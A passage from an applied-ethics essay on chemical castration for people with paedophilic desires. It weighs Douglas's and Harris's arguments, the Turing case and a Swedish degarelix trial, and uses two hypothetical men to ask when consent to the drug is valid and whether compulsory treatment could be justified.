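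Douglas had already offered two answers to the worry about freedom. An unwanted emotion can itself limit a person's freedom, so weakening it may leave him better able to do what he thinks right. And even if he loses some freedom to have bad motives and act on them, that freedom may be worth less than the harm he avoids. In a 2013 reply to Harris, Douglas argued that Harris's objections show only that altering emotions directly is sometimes wrong. He conceded that further argument might strengthen one objection, the worry that people would alter the wrong emotions and become morally worse. Turing's treatment was a similar mistake, since it suppressed a desire that needed no correction.

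The Swedish trial gives each side some support. Degarelix didn't improve the men's empathy, so it did not seem to give them the moral understanding that Harris values. But it didn't remove their freedom to do wrong either, since a man with little testosterone can still abuse a child, perhaps out of anger or a wish for control. This weakens Harris's objection, and it also means that the injection doesn't guarantee safety.

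### A man who asks and a man who accepts

Erik has never touched a child, fears that he might, and calls the helpline to ask for the drug. Douglas's argument fits him well, because the desire gets in the way of how he wants to live, much as Mimi's craving for heroin does. He has good reason to weaken it, both for his own sake and for children's.

Erik already used his freedom when he decided to seek treatment, and he can stop the injections if he changes his mind. Harris could say that Erik would deserve more credit if he resisted without help. But it would be perverse to ask him to keep a dangerous temptation so that he can keep earning that credit, especially since a child would be harmed if he failed.

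Dean is in prison for abusing a child. His desires don't trouble him, and like the contented murderer, he would refuse a cure if nothing else depended on it. He agrees to take the drug because he will be released two years early. Douglas's original argument doesn't settle his case, because it concerns people who choose to improve their motives for good reasons, and Dean only wants to go home. Harris's objection that such drugs restrict freedom doesn't settle it either. Prison already restricts Dean's freedom to abuse children, and few people would think he should be released for that reason.

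Dean's reasons don't make his consent worthless. People often accept treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with health, such as keeping a job. The consequences of refusing matter more. Suppose he is serving a fair six-year sentence and could leave after four years if he takes the drug. If he refuses, he serves the time he would have served anyway, so the offer gives him an extra option. Now suppose the parole board would otherwise release him after four years, but will keep him in prison if he refuses the drug. Then the state would be punishing him for refusing, and his agreement would be a response to a threat.

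By this test, Turing's consent could not justify his treatment, because his alternative was prison and the state had no right to imprison him. An offer of early release can be fair only if the longer sentence would also have been fair.

### Consent and compulsion

Some people ask why the state should need an offender's consent to give him a drug when it doesn't need his consent to imprison him. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *On plans to extend use of chemical castration for sex offenders* points out that the importance of consent depends partly on what the drug is for. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to treat him for his own good, whereas prison and quarantine protect other people and don't require consent. The post argues that giving offenders these drugs without their consent may be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2014 paper, Douglas likewise suggested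 that committing a crime might make a person liable to some kinds of medical treatment, and doubted that a right to bodily integrity could rule this out.

The comparison with prison is fair, but at present it counts against compulsory treatment. Prison keeps Dean away from children while he is there, but nobody has shown how well the drug would protect them after his release. The drug also carries risks that prison doesn't, including bone loss, which the review *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders* describes as a common side effect of a related medicine. An unwilling man could also take other drugs to counteract the treatment.

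Compulsion could also make treatment less effective. Winder and colleagues want the English service to expand but argue strongly against making it mandatory. They fear that prisoners would stop trusting the people who treat them and take less part in therapy, which might increase the risk of reoffending. The case for imposing the drug on men who had already abused children would be much stronger if a large trial showed that it prevented many offences and had only mild side effects. Even then, a court would need to consider whether supervision or therapy could protect children equally well.

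So different people should make different parts of the decision. Dean's opinion of his desire doesn't affect whether it is dangerous, and a court may judge that it is. But the court should have to say who would be harmed if he acted on it, and how, which no court could have done in Turing's case. While the evidence remains this weak, Dean should decide whether to suppress the desire with a drug. Erik can decide for himself without anyone else judging his desire bad, though a doctor still has to agree that the drug is reasonably safe for him.

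Either man's consent means little unless he knows that the drug may suppress all of his sexual desire, that it could damage his bones and that nobody knows how well it prevents abuse. A doctor who doesn't work for the prison should explain this to Dean and watch both men for suicidal thoughts. Each must also be able to stop taking the drug. If Dean stops after his early release, the state may reasonably send him back to serve the rest of his original sentence, but it should not add to that sentence because he changed his mind.
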